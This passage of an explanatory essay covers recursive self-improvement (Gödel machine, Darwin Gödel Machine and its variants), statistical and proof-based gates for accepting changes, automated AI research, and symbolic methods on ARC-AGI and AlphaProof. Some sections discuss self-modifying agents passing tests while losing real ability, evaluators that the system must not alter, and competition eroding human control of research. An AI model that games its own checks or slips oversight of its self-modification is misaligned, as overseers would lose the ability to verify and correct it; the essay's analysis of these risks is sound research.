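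Cheaper computation would help there too, since developers could afford larger models or more attempts per problem in reinforcement learning. But the evidence for large savings comes mostly from small models that serve one user, while reinforcement learning generates many answers at once, which GPUs do well. The hardware's speed might matter more if a brain-like algorithm already existed. Intel says Hala Point can run its full set of spiking neurons 20 times faster than a human brain.

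Continual learning is the ability that neuromorphic chips seem most likely to improve. Each weight is stored beside its neuron, so a chip can adjust it during use without sending data elsewhere. Intel hopes that future language models will learn this way instead of being retrained periodically. Each update would then take fewer resources, but networks that learn continually tend to overwrite what they learned earlier. Preventing this requires a better learning rule, which researchers could develop on ordinary hardware.

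## Must self-improvement be proved, or is testing enough?

A program that rewrites itself needs a way to decide which changes to keep. The Gödel machine keeps a change only after proving that it helps, while the self-improving systems that work in practice rely on tests. Proof gives a stronger guarantee, but no method can recognise every improvement, and nobody knows how to state formally that a trained network has become more intelligent. Systems that rely on tests have made large gains in programming ability, but a change can pass the tests and still make a system worse in ways they don't measure.

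### No certifier can recognise every improvement

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves its limit on automatic certification in a deliberately simple setting. An agent is a program, which scores 1 if it stops and prints 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. A certifier is another program, which examines an old agent and a proposed replacement and always stops with a verdict. No certifier can accept every replacement that scores higher and reject all the others.

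The proof builds a replacement that the certifier must misjudge. Suppose the old agent scores 0. The replacement, q, runs the certifier on itself and then acts against the verdict:

- If the certifier accepts q, then q prints 0. It scores 0, so the certifier has accepted a change that was no improvement.
- If the certifier rejects q, then q prints 1. It scores 1, so the certifier has missed a real improvement.

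Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in logic, guarantees that a program can work with a complete description of itself, so such a q exists for every certifier.

The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Random choices don't help, because if a certifier flipped coins and was wrong at most a third of the time, a computer could run it on every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict, which would always be right. Hiding the certifier's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists. It is also impossible in general to find even one improvement in a list that contains some. However, the theorem assumes no limit on how long agents can run, and it doesn't cover a certifier that consults people.

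Schmidhuber answered this kind of objection in his 2003 paper on the Gödel machine. The machine only has to find some rewrites that it can prove useful, and it can ignore the rest. Similarly, programmers can prove that many particular programs will stop, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program.

A certifier that demands a proof never accepts a false improvement if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real ones. To show that a new agent is better than the old one, it may have to prove that the old agent runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove this for every program that runs forever. We can't tell from this result whether the missed improvements are the ones a seed AI would need.

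### Time limits and drift

Engineers avoid the theorem by limiting how long a test can run. If there is a fixed number of candidates and each gets T steps, the certifier can run them all and choose one that scores higher. The trick behind q then fails because the certifier needs more than T steps, so a candidate that runs the certifier runs out of time.

The guarantee now covers only the timed score, which can rise while real ability falls. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks but takes slightly too long on each, so its timed score is 0. An update lets it solve one task in time but makes it unable to solve another. Its timed score rises to 1, although it can now solve only nine tasks. After five such updates, its timed score is 5, but it can solve only five tasks.

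Every update in this example passed a fair test. Repeating the test occasionally with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but it would not reveal the loss of a skill that the benchmark doesn't cover.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a programming agent that edits its own code and tests the results. As Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe it, the agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has five steps:

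1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a total of 200.
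5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four children, its weight drops to 0.1. A childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.05, so the system occasionally returns to weak agents too.

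The first agent solved 20% of a subset of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful edits were ones a human programmer might make, such as letting the agent view selected lines of a file, or having it make several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best.

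Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

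When the first agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose to 39%, so about 19 of the 30 points gained did not require an editor that was itself improving. The other 11 points are the evidence for recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. More direct evidence is that 51% of the children in the full system could still edit code, against 33% when the first agent made every edit. But the full system cost about twice as much to run as the version with a fixed editor, and the paper reports repeated runs only for Polyglot.

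The archive mattered even more, because the line of agents that led to the winner included two that scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. A Gödel machine could in principle accept a temporary loss, since it judges a change by its long-term results, but it would first have to prove that the later gain would follow.

Overfitting is a concern because o1 was given each task's hidden tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign that agents had stored answers. The agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with the agent developed on Polyglot raising the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

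### The Huxley, Red Queen and Mendel variants

Three later systems changed how the search chooses parents, judges agents and plans edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber helped to design, changed the choice of parent. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. Huxley therefore pools the test results of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent passes 6 of its own 10 tests, but its family, including itself, passes only 10 of 40. Another passes 5 of 10, and its family passes 24 of 40. Huxley will usually choose the second as a parent. If Huxley could measure each family's potential perfectly, this rule would be enough to implement a Gödel machine for a fixed measure of success.

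Huxley reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, but with a different language model from Darwin's, so the two results are hard to compare. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) tested Huxley's way of choosing parents on tasks the search had never used. The method raised the average Polyglot score from 57.4% to 64.0% over twelve runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 22.0% to 25.7% with the older GPT-4o. These searches were small and started from a very simple scaffold, but they suggest typical gains on new tasks may be well below the best-known figures.

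The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves its AI reviewers as well as its agents. During each period of the search, the same reviewer grades every agent's work. At the end of the period, a new reviewer can replace the old one, but only if it agrees more closely with a fixed set of known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old reviewer. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the resulting agent solved 82.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 75.0% for a Huxley-style search with fixed evaluation.

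Results were less clear where no automatic test exists. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers the system wrote, compared with 21.8% for the Huxley-style search, but one of the reviewers came from the Red Queen search. In competition mathematics, the system's proofs averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a prover designed by people, but fewer of them earned full marks (48% against 55%). One reviewer also accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier ones had accepted.

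*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence before each edit. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine learn from one failed task at a time. A Mendel agent can also compare its attempts at two tasks, or study how an agent from another family handled the same task. If an agent fails a task that requires four skills, any of them could be at fault. If it also fails a task that shares only one of those skills, that skill is the most likely cause. With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the system raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The finished scaffold scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it was not tuned only to the model that produced it.

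### What stays fixed

In all four systems, the weights of the underlying language model never change. In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, distinguish improving the model from improving the scaffold. Changes to a scaffold are quick to make and easy to undo, while changes to the weights take longer but can make a system better at many tasks at once. The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot alter its archive or its rule for choosing parents, so it is less self-referential than Schmidhuber's design, which can change any part of its software.

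A better scaffold can bring out a lot of ability that a model already has, but this gain can shrink when the model gets more time to think. In the DeepSWE results, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort solved 68.8% of tasks with a standard scaffold and 82.1% with the Red Queen scaffold. At high effort, it solved 83.0% and 85.7%. Even a scaffold search that continued indefinitely would probably be limited by its model, so a route to superintelligence would also need to produce better models.

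Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training code. This would remove the fixed limit, but testing would take far more computation, since each candidate might need a new training run. Errors would also be harder to trace, because engineers can't read changed weights the way they can read changed code.

### Statistical certificates

A higher test score is weak evidence of improvement when scores are noisy. If a change makes no real difference, the new version will still score higher about half the time. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports experiments with a rule that accepted every update with a higher score. On average, 46% of the updates it accepted brought no real improvement.

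Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine is a middle way between proof and ordinary testing. It compares each candidate with the current version on fresh data and accepts the candidate only if the result would be very unlikely without a real improvement. Testing each candidate at the standard 5% significance level would not be strict enough. If the tests were independent, the chance of accepting at least one of 40 useless candidates would be 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%.

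The Statistical Gödel Machine therefore shares out one error budget over its whole life. On attempt k, the allowed chance of a false acceptance is

0.05 / [k(k + 1)]

The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. Because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), nearly all the terms cancel when added, and the total never exceeds 5%. So the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help is at most 5%, even over endless attempts.

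This guarantee requires a lot of data. By a formula in the paper, about 59,000 paired comparisons are enough to give a two-point improvement a 90% chance of acceptance on the first attempt, and about 126,000 on the hundredth. This number grows slowly with the number of attempts, but it quadruples when the improvement is halved. In one experiment, 30 pairs of training runs showed an average gain of 2.2 points in image recognition, but 30 pairs were far too few for a certificate.

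Wu and colleagues tested the method on a numerical problem with known answers. A rule based on a quick comparison accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted none and finished with slightly better performance, but used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each candidate did just as well with fewer evaluations. In simulations where most gains were small, the strict budget led the system to accept only 0.3 useful changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary test.

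The method has also worked on a real neural network, in a test of only two updates. It accepted the first, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%, and rejected the second, which made almost no difference. The certificate covers only the chosen measure of performance. The system must also be unable to change the evaluator or the record of the error budget, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite its own proof searcher.

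### Limits on statistical gates

A fixed lifetime budget for error can eventually stop improvement. Wu and colleagues proved that if each attempt can provide only a limited amount of evidence, the system will accept only a finite number of changes, however long it runs. In their simulations the theoretical limit is extremely high, so the result doesn't predict when a real system would stop. A system could avoid the limit by collecting more evidence per attempt as it goes on.

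Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, found a similar conflict for gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe from their measurable features. When the two groups overlap, a stricter gate also rejects more safe changes. If the features follow bell curves whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart, the best gate accepts this share of the safe changes:

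Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

Here δ is the chance of accepting an unsafe change, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. Suppose Δ = 1 and we allow a total of one expected mistake across a million proposed changes, so δ is one in a million. The gate's cut-off must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. That is 3.75 standard deviations above the average safe change, so only about 87 in a million safe changes would pass.

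A sound proof of safety avoids this trade-off because it never accepts an unsafe change, whatever the cut-off. Scrivens tried a simple version on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The method accepted a change only if the new weights stayed close enough to a known safe setting, and it accepted about 35% of the safe changes. But it relied on estimates of how sensitive the model was to changes in its weights, and it did not establish whether a change was useful.

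The calculation also underestimates gates that can gather more evidence. If the overlap came from random noise, 25 independent measurements of each change would increase the separation from 1 to 5 standard deviations, and the gate would accept about 60% of the safe changes at the same risk. More measurements would not help if safe and unsafe changes looked the same on every feature the gate could observe.

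Gao, Qi and Cui relax the standard instead. Their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are bad, rather than the chance of accepting any bad update. Each accepted update allows a little more risk later, so the gate doesn't have to keep getting stricter. In their experiments, the share of accepted updates that brought no real improvement fell to 2.8%, and final performance was higher than with the other statistical gates. This standard is sensible for changes in speed or accuracy, where a later update can repair a mistake, but it is much less reassuring for changes to the system's goals, where a single error could last.

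### Whether AI-written proofs revive the proof-based route

Language models can now produce very long proofs in Lean, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026. Finding proofs is therefore a smaller obstacle for a Gödel machine than it was, but its builders would still need to define exactly what makes a new network better.

Such a statement would have to describe the old and new networks, describe the tasks they will face, and define success on those tasks. Describing the networks is possible because a network is only a very long list of arithmetic operations. The tasks and the definition of success are easy to state for a fixed benchmark, but in that case a computer can run both networks and compare their scores, so a proof adds nothing to the test. A proof could go beyond testing for future scientific research, but no one can write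 down which problems will arise or what would count as a good answer to each.

Proof is more practical for parts of a system with exact specifications. A developer might replace a subroutine with a faster one and prove that both always give the same output. AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying matrices is a similar improvement, since anyone can check with algebra that it gives the right answer. A Gödel machine could build on many such changes, and AI-written proofs make them easier to find. But such changes mostly make a system faster or more reliable. New abilities have come mainly from training, where developers have to test whether a change helps.

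Better theorem provers would not remove the Löbian obstacle either. They can find more of the proofs that exist, but not one that Löb's theorem rules out. AI-written proofs therefore strengthen the case for proving particular properties of each new version, much as Fallenstein and Soares expected, but they do little for a machine that would require proof that it had improved overall.

### Drexler's argument for automated research

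Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that rapid AI progress does not require an agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of tasks such as proposing designs, writing code, running experiments and judging results, which developers can automate one at a time. Better AI provides better research tools, which help produce better AI. This recursive improvement takes place across a whole research organisation rather than within a single program.

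Drexler considered automating AI research the most direct route to an intelligence explosion. Anyone able to build an agent that could redesign itself would first need AI that was good at AI research. They could apply that AI to research straight away, without putting it inside an agent with its own long-term goals. People could also inspect and test the results before using them.

AlphaEvolve is an early example. DeepMind reported in 2025 that it had sped up an important calculation in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on, and cut total training time by 1%. The gain was small, but the improved training process could help produce the next model, and AlphaEvolve did not have to alter its own weights.

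The main objection comes from Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that systems that choose their own actions will outperform tools that wait for instructions, partly because they can decide what to learn and which experiments to run. If so, competition will give developers strong reasons to hand over more of the research process, until an automated laboratory differs little from a self-improving agent. This objection leaves Drexler's account of the route largely intact, but it weakens his expectation that people would keep control of each step.

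### Evidence from METR and TasteVal

The best evidence that automated research already speeds up AI progress comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave it access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

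This fits Drexler's argument well. Anthropic's researchers use existing models to help develop new ones, and nobody has to prove that a new set of weights is better. But the estimate covers only one company, and outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster progress on well-specified tasks may also not carry over to tasks that require judgement.

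Doubling the pace of research may also require making some of its parts much more than twice as fast. If AI does 60% of the work ten times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of the original time, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. Going faster still would require speeding up the remaining 40%, which in AI research includes choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them.

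*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended AI research problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

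If this result holds more widely, AI can speed up research even when computing power is scarce, because it needs fewer experiments to make the same progress. That would remove one of the strongest reasons to expect automated research to stall. But eight problems are a small sample, and a trend of less than a year is a poor basis for a long forecast. Epoch AI's workplace test also found weaknesses in models' research, which suggests that their skill at choosing experiments may not extend to every kind of research.

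The results differ from Drexler's picture in one respect. He expected many specialised services to share the work, but a single general-purpose model designed the experiments in *TasteVal*, and models of the same kind write code and prove theorems. When a company uses such a model to develop its successor, the process comes close to Yudkowsky's seed AI, except that people still decide which changes to adopt and test each new model before relying on it.

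## Does built-in symbolic structure still help learning systems?

The leading language models learn their knowledge instead of getting it from hand-written rules, but they also use symbolic systems when they write and run programs or submit proofs to Lean. Engineers can design symbolic structure into a model, give it symbolic tools such as a Python interpreter, or use a symbolic program to check its answers. The evidence is strongest for checkers, at least where passing the check is enough to show that an answer is correct. Tools also help, but the case for built-in structure has weakened as models have improved.

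### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems. It argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation beat methods that rely on what people know about a subject. In chess, deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

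Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Suppose expert knowledge makes a program ten times as efficient. If the price of computation halves every two years, a program without that knowledge matches the first program's original performance in under seven years. But cheaper hardware helps both programs, so the one with expert knowledge should keep its tenfold lead. Sutton's conclusion therefore depends on his claim that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it worse at using extra computation.

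Chess has since produced evidence on both sides. The engine Stockfish began using a neural network to judge positions in 2020 and dropped the last of its hand-written rules for doing so in 2024. But its search still relies on shortcuts that people designed, and it remains among the strongest engines in the world.

In the essay, Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. Symbolic programs have always searched, so his argument does not favor neural networks alone. He objects to building in knowledge about a particular subject, such as space, objects or symmetry. He wants engineers to build in only the general methods by which a system can discover such things for itself.

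### Brooks's reply

Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to a different part of the work. People still choose the network's design, collect the training data and label it. His main example is the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. It applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately on the left and the right. A detector that covers 3 × 3 pixels needs nine weights for a whole 200 × 200 image, compared with about 360,000 if each position had its own weights.

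Brooks also described a network that misclassified a stop sign with tape on it as a speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and their vision corrects for changes in lighting. The network had not learned to make that correction from tens of millions of images.

Sutton had already accepted convolution as one of the few things worth building in, so the two disagree mainly about how much structure a network needs. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a transformer with much less built-in knowledge of images than convolutional networks have. It did worse than convolutional networks when both trained on about 1.3 million images, and slightly better when both trained on about 300 million. Built-in structure apparently substitutes for data, so it matters most when data is scarce.

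A reader's comment on Brooks's post suggests a useful test for built-in knowledge: it should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. This is hard to achieve for images but much easier for proofs.

### Marcus and Cao on the limits of networks

Neurosymbolic researchers think that learning needs explicit symbols as well as more data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made an early version of this case in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. Suppose a simple network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers but trains only on even ones, which all end in 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. The last input is always 0, so its weights never change, and the network learns to end every answer in 0. Given 1111, it returns 1110. A person infers the rule "output = input", which contains a variable and works for any number.

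Marcus was right about that kind of network, but transformers avoid this particular fault because they reuse the same weights at every position in a text. In 2022, Anthropic researchers also found circuits in language models that continue a repeated sequence even when its tokens are random. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" comes up again, the circuit predicts "B", whatever A and B are. The network has learned something close to a rule with variables without anyone building one in.

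Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, which still has small holes however tightly it is woven. He argues that a model can only recombine what it has stored because its weights are fixed once training ends, whereas people arrived at ideas such as number and entropy by continually revising a graph of concepts. Cao wants to join language models to a symbolic procedure that can change its own concepts.

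The company's published evidence is thin. According to an article in Transformer, an engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. The company calls the design a success. But scientists have published papers on lattices inspired by butterfly wings for decades, and when the article's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it proposed something similar. This shows that an ordinary language model could come up with the idea, but not that the two designs are equally good, since neither the writer nor the editor is an engineer.

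Cao may be right that new ideas need explicit structures that can change, but this doesn't mean that engineers have to supply a separate symbolic system to hold them. A laptop's processor never changes, yet it can run programs nobody had thought of when it was made, because the new structure is in its memory. A language model with fixed weights can likewise write down a new concept, use it and revise it.

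### AlexNot and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, are a good test of these claims. A puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to recolour every plus-shaped yellow cluster light blue. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance, and a few examples are far too few for ordinary training.

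AlexNot, a 2026 program, tackles the puzzles without a neural network. It searches for the program that best compresses the examples, as Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. A program that lists every coloured square can reproduce the examples exactly, but it is long and doesn't help with a new grid. A short program that reproduces them has probably captured the rule. AlexNot finds such programs by an evolutionary search, which varies candidates and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers guide the search. They cover basic ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement and counting.

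AlexNot solved 13.33% of the 120 public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each, at a total cost of less than half a cent. Case and Danger compare this score with the top three in the 2025 contest, but it is close only to the third. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, lists those three at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, for about $0.20 a puzzle. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, the combined system scored 31.53%.

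Scores have risen very quickly since then. Frieder's system, in the table below, uses an open language model to write and test programs for each puzzle (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). The contest results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles | Cost or hardware |
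|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public set | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | 24.0% | Private set | $0.20 a puzzle |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | Contest leaderboard | Contest hardware |
| Model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch | 35.69% | Contest leaderboard | – |
| Frieder's system | 87.22% | Contest leaderboard | Four L4 GPUs for 12 hours |
| Fields Model, 2026 winner | 91.25% | Private set | Contest hardware |
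| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize's own test | – |

The sets of puzzles differ, so small gaps in the table mean little. The combined score suggests that AlexNot and NVARC solve partly different puzzles. If AlexNot solved only puzzles that NVARC also solved, it would add nothing to NVARC's score. If their successes were unrelated, scores of 24.0% and 13.3% would combine to about 34%.

AlexNot is still far behind, though, as a route to high ability. A budget of $0.20 a puzzle would let it search about 5,700 times as long, but as in the Gödel machine's search for proofs, this might reach programs only a few instructions longer. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that symbolic reasoning can add something cheap and readable to a neural system, not as a proposal to return to purely symbolic AI. The result with NVARC supports their claim for the neural systems of 2025, but it is unknown whether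 AlexNot would add anything to a system that already scores above 90%.

The results also count against a view that ARC Prize's founders held two years earlier. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) wrote that deep learning was not enough to win the contest. They could reply that reasoning models do more than ordinary deep learning. Late in 2024, Chollet suggested that OpenAI's o3 was in effect searching through programs written in natural language. If so, that search arose from training, without a symbolic component designed for it.

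### Does a designed vocabulary help?

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. One language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, attempted the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in two ways. It solved 93 when it gave the final grids directly. When it had to write a program that turned each "before" grid into its "after" grid, the best method solved 68, though with fewer calls to the model. With a newer version of Gemini, direct answers led by more than 30 puzzles.

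The programs used a vocabulary of 91 functions the team had built from the training puzzles, such as one that finds enclosed holes in a grid. When the team let the model write ordinary Python instead, it did better in all 15 comparisons. This is what Sutton would predict, since the model had learned Python from a huge amount of human code and the special vocabulary hindered it. The vocabulary's one advantage was that an evolutionary search could easily recombine its functions. After a short search with no further calls to the model, the two versions performed almost equally well.

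Evolutionary search with this vocabulary and no language model solved nothing. AlexNot reached 13.33%, so a purely symbolic search can do better when good pattern-matchers guide it. Even so, a learned source of guesses helped far more than either design.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also applied their method to quantum computers, which need programs called decoders to identify which errors have occurred. Human knowledge was more useful here. Searches that started from experts' published decoders beat searches that started from a language model's proposals in all five comparisons. The designed vocabulary helped to find fast decoders but excluded a more accurate one. When DeepMind's AlphaEvolve could write any Python code, it found a slower decoder that failed on 1.95% of tests, compared with the 4.26% it reached within the vocabulary.

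### Programs and notation that models write for themselves

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

An agent could play a game by keeping notes in plain words or by writing a program that simulates the game. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of one agent on 25 public games. The first only had to keep notes. The second also had to maintain a simulation, the third also had to keep simplifying it, and the fourth also received programs to check whether the simulation reproduced everything the agent had seen so far.

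| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Simulation | With simplifying | With simplifying and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulation lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with checking scored highest in every setting, but it used about two to three times as many resources as the version with notes and led it by only 2.3 points in the strongest setting. Using a better model with more effort made a much larger difference. Each agent played each game only once, so the small gaps may be due to chance. All four versions could write and run Python at any time, so the experiment tests whether people should require a symbolic model of the game, not whether code is useful.

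With the later GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, the version with notes completed every level and needed 41% fewer actions than people. That model was released after the games became public, so its training data may have included them. Games that are not openly available give a safer comparison, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on a set of these. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and the run cost about $26,000. When it could also keep its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

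Astra's notes are the best answer so far to Cao's argument. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In one note, it planned to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to length 2, then shorten the first to 1. In a separate test where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. The notes and programs are explicit structures that a model with fixed weights created and revised during use. But the games have exact rules and clear goals, so inventing a notation for one is much easier than inventing a concept like entropy.

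A system also needs memory, because it cannot build on concepts, symbolic or not, that it forgets between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games after solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long histories tripled its score.

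### AlphaProof and the value of a checker

DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, is a clear example of a system that combines learning with symbolic structure. Its network takes the list of statements that remain to be proved and suggests a tactic, a command that transforms one of them. Lean, a proof checker, either rejects the tactic or returns a new list. For example, to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards, the induction tactic replaces the statement with two easier ones: that it holds for 0, and that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1.

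AlphaProof searches through promising tactics much as AlphaZero searches through moves. Each tactic has a reward of −1, so if a proof needs about six more steps, its current state has a value of about −6. Training on finished proofs improves both the network's suggestions and its estimates of how many steps remain. Few problems exist in Lean, so a language model translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into tens of millions of formal versions. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still train on the mistranslated problems and Lean still checked the proofs. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generated related versions and trained on those before trying again.

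At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of about 600 contestants solved. A second DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

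A year later, language models from OpenAI and DeepMind scored 35 points within the normal time limit, reading the problems and writing their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. Formal checking was therefore unnecessary for a gold medal, partly because human judges can read a proof of a few pages. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved the same number of problems with Lean proofs.

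A checker matters much more for longer proofs. The Riemann proof, for example, is far too long to check quickly by reading. During training, a checker also avoids the weakness of AI graders, which can reward arguments that are merely plausible.

Lean also fits the Bitter Lesson well. Its human-written rules specify which proof steps are valid, but not which ones to take. Lean therefore rejects every invalid proof but leaves the system free to find methods that no mathematician would have suggested. More computation can then go into search and learning, the two methods that Sutton recommends. The rules of Go gave AlphaZero the same advantage.

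Lean can only check the proof of the formal statement it receives, so people still have to make sure that the statement means what they intended. Outside mathematics, the check is usually incomplete. In the ARC-AGI-2 experiment by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, the model and the search found programs that reproduced every example for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but no method solved more than 68. The programs that failed had passed the only available check but had the wrong rule. Searching four times as much did not change the result in any of the runs that had reached their limit. A scientific theory can also fit all the existing data and be wrong, but a scientist can run a new experiment to distinguish it from its rivals.

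## Does the brain's efficiency show that current AI lacks something?

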